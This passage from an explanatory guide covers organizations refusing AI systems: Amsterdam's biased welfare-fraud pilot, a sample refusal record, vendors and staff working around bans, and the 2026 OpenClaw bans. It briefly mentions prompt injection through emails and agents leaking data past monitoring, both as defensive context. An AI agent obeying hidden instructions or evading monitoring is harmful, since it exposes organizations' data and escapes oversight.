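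In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been realistic, the system would have recovered this money in under three months, so Groot Wassink gave up a large promised benefit as well as the money already spent.

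### Whether Amsterdam stopped at the right time

Several critics think Amsterdam should have stopped sooner. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the problems were impossible to fix, because correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could still leave a bias against migrant women. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. She and some colleagues asked what else the money could have paid for, such as staff to contact people in person. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did.

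Others wanted the pilot to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed it, would have liked about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers, who have their own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

In the pilot, the model did no better than the caseworkers, flagged more people and had a similar bias. Chen's question would be a strong objection if the model had done better than the caseworkers and the city had rejected it for not being perfect. De Koning's argument is better than it looks, because the pilot was small. If 3% of the 1,600 applications were fraudulent, that is only 48 cases, too few for a precise comparison. But more testing would have exposed more applicants to a system that was doing worse than planned, and the team had already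 corrected it once. Groot Wassink's decision seems right on this evidence.

It is harder to say whether the city should have stopped in March 2022. Stopping then would have saved some money and spared some applicants, but the city would not have had the test results showing that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Those results are valuable only if the city uses them. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. If the city never publishes the report or does not act on it, the Participation Council's case for stopping early becomes much stronger.

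### What to write down

Amsterdam's public record of the decision is poor. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023, two months before Groot Wassink's announcement, and gives no reason. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model can choose applications for investigation better than a staff member. That claim might lead another city to copy the idea.

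Dissent can also disappear from the record. A university's media notice for Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The council improved the design, but its main advice was to stop. An organization should therefore record objections in the objectors' own words.

Chappidi and Singh hope that studying abandoned systems will make non-development "more visible and defensible". A one-page written record can do the same inside a single organization. The furniture retailer's record might look like this (the details are invented).

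| Entry | Refund agent, decided on 4 March |
|---|---|
| Proposal | An agent that reads complaints, checks orders and pays refunds of up to $500 without approval. Finance tested the vendor's February version |
| Alternatives | **No action:** customers wait nine days. **Scanning returns, with a fixed rule:** refunds under $100 go out at once and the rest take about three days. **An agent that only drafts:** saves little, because most of the wait is in the warehouse |
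| Decisive findings | The payment provider could not issue a token with a spending limit by 1 March. The agent paid the wrong amount in 17 of 1,000 test cases, and the limit was 10. Either finding would have ended the project |
| Cost of refusing | Once scanning starts, customers with refunds of $100 or more will wait up to three days longer than they would with the agent |
| Dissent | Head of customer service: "We never tested the clerks on the same 1,000 cases. They may be no better." |
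| What the refusal covers | Any system that pays refunds without a person's approval, under any name, including new features in software we already use. The fixed rule for refunds under $100 is exempt |
| Conditions for reopening | The provider offers a token with a spending limit, and a new version makes no more than 10 errors in 1,000 new cases |
| Review date | 1 September. The operations director will check whether the conditions have changed |

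This dissent is useful because the retailer can act on it by having finance test the clerks before September. If the clerks do worse than the agent did, the retailer should set a new limit before it tests another agent.

A refusal differs from a deferral even when it has a review date. A deferred proposal stays open, and the team usually keeps working on it. After a refusal, the team moves to other work, the agent loses its credentials, and the decision stands unless someone makes a new proposal. The review date only prompts someone to check whether the reasons for refusing still apply.

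### How a refused system comes back

A refusal can fail because the system moves somewhere else. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its cars to Arizona within days. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars there struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. A Californian permit might not have prevented such a death, but the state's decision moved the testing instead of ending it. The same can happen within a company if one department refuses an agent and the vendor approaches another.

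A vendor can also change a product that an organization has rejected and offer it again. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, a practice that critics had challenged as unfair and unscientific. It went on using algorithms to score what applicants said. An employer would have had good reason to reconsider the product if it had refused it because of the facial analysis, but not if it had refused to let any algorithm score its applicants. The employer can tell which case applies if it recorded the findings that led it to refuse.

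After an organization refuses a function, a vendor can still add it to software the organization already uses. North Country Hospital may get AI through an upgrade rather than a new purchase, so its committee reviews approved tools again after major upgrades. The hospital will start using a new records system from Epic in spring 2027 and expects it to have many more AI features by then. An organization can ask vendors for notice of such features and for a way to keep them switched off. Someone should also check the settings after each upgrade, since a new feature may be on by default.

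Finally, staff may keep using a refused tool without approval, which is known as shadow use. Fortune (2025), in an article on the MIT report behind the 95% figure, reports that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to a language model, while employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. Most of this would have been chatbot use, and many of the companies had probably never refused a tool. But it shows how easily staff can get around an official decision when the tool is free and already on their phones.

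### The OpenClaw bans

In 2026 many organizations tried at the same time to ban OpenClaw, an agent that developer Peter Steinberger had launched in November 2025. It runs on a user's own computer with that user's permissions and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read email, manage a calendar, organize files and run commands.

By early February, three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had told staff not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao's ban covered its internal network and work devices (Seo, 2026, *AI Freely Controls Computers*). Danggeun blocked access to OpenClaw and to Moltbook, a social network for such agents. According to Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao*, the companies judged that their existing security systems could not control an agent with access to internal systems and data. The network security firm Cisco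 had warned that such an agent could leak data through channels that ordinary monitoring tools struggle to detect. By the standard of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the companies had a sound reason to refuse.

Kim Sunghoon, the chief executive of the Korean AI company Upstage, favoured caution but also wanted people to "test and build as much as we can", according to Asiae's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You*. A ban on work devices still allows such testing on a separate computer that holds no company data. Kakao has connected PlayMCP, its platform for developers, to OpenClaw, as DigitalToday reports. Its ban on staff use addresses a different risk. A customer who connects OpenClaw to a personal calendar puts their own data at risk, whereas an employee could expose everyone's.

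China's restrictions were broader and less uniform. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal. Some employees could not use it even on personal phones connected to the company's network. Other notices allowed it with prior approval, which is closer to restricted deployment. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, according to *China bans OpenClaw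 from government computers and issues security guidelines* (Tom's Hardware).

It is safer to ban what the software does, for example "any program that can control a work computer and send messages without approval", and to give product names only as examples. Several Chinese cities were subsidizing companies that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent, Alibaba, MiniMax and others had released their own versions, such as MiniMax's MaxClaw. A ban that listed only "OpenClaw" could have missed all of these. OpenClaw had also earlier been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and Kakao's notice listed all three names.

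### Whether the bans lasted

There is little evidence on whether staff obeyed. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use of OpenClaw kept growing despite the warnings. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* reports that in February the security firm Token Security found OpenClaw running on employees' devices in up to 22% of the customer environments it monitored. So the agent had spread widely at work within weeks of becoming popular, but many of those customers may not have banned it. In China, people began offering paid removal services on resale sites, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026), so at least some users wanted to get rid of OpenClaw.

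The bans seem to have remained official policy into the autumn. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, wrote on 29 September that IT departments in most organizations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin based this on feedback from organizations, not a survey, and was announcing a new version meant to solve the problem. *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (Monitor, 2026), in a Slovenian computer magazine, also describes mass bans by company IT departments. Some of the apparent obedience may just be lost interest, since *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that public interest had fallen well below its March peak.

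The product has changed since the first bans. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger isolation from the rest of the computer, permissions based on a user's role, and better auditing. The enterprise version that Lin announced was still in development. In *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, Palazzolo expected many other companies to offer "enterprise-ready" versions.

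A company that banned OpenClaw in February because it couldn't monitor or contain the agent now has a reason to reconsider the ban. It should test the new controls against its original objections, because a new label doesn't mean they have been resolved. Auditing might resolve the objection about monitoring, for example, but it won't stop hidden instructions in an email from misleading the agent. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged in their security documentation, as quoted by American Banker in February, that "prompt injection is not solved". A company that never wrote down why it banned the agent will have to start its review from scratch.

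### Making a refusal hold

The first practical step is to revoke the agent's credentials. Removing an agent from a laptop doesn't cancel the tokens it has used, and anyone who has copied one can keep using it until it expires or someone revokes it. Employees can connect OpenClaw to a company's chat channels, its ticketing system and cloud services that hold more keys. An administrator has to cancel the agent's access at each service and replace any password or key that the agent could read. Credentials from an official pilot also need to be revoked, because a forgotten test account could let someone restart the agent without a new decision.

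Next, the organization can block installation. On work computers, it can allow only approved programs to run and use security software that flags unusual behaviour, such as a developer's tool opening sensitive files. An employee could still run an agent at home and give it a work password, so the organization can also allow only managed devices to sign in to its accounts. These measures block harmless programs too, so staff need a quick way to request exceptions.

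Blocking works better if staff have something else to use. Kaspersky's *Taming shadow-AI on corporate devices* explains how to block popular AI tools but warns that a complete ban sends users looking for other tools. Kaspersky sells security software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the limits of blocking. A good substitute does the part of the job that staff cared about, without the access that led to the refusal. If the furniture retailer's clerks mostly wanted help replying to angry customers, an approved drafting tool that can't send email or pay refunds may be enough. If they wanted shorter queues, the retailer needs to install the warehouse scanners it listed as an alternative.

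The organization should also tell staff why it refused. City AM's *Openclaw just showed how fast your workforce can outrun your controls* argues that leaders need to explain why they set limits as well as which tools they allow, because blanket bans lead staff to experiment in secret. This is an opinion piece, but its advice is easy to follow. The retailer's notice could read: "Please don't use AI agents to pay refunds. We can't yet limit how much they spend. You can use the approved tool to draft replies, and we will look at this again on 1 September." It could add that anyone who has already installed an agent can report it within two weeks without being punished. The Chinese notices also asked staff to report what they had installed, but people who expect punishment will probably keep quiet.

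Someone then has to check that the decision is being followed. If 5% of the retailer's work laptops still have a forbidden agent, an IT technician who inspects 40 laptops at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one. Looking through the list of programs connected to the company's email accounts is quicker and may find agents that run on home computers.

If these checks keep finding the same agent, the retailer should ask the people using it what they need it for before tightening the controls. They may not understand the risk, and a better explanation could help. They may also have found a use that the original proposal missed. In that case the retailer should still remove the agent, but bring the review forward and add what the users have learned to the record.
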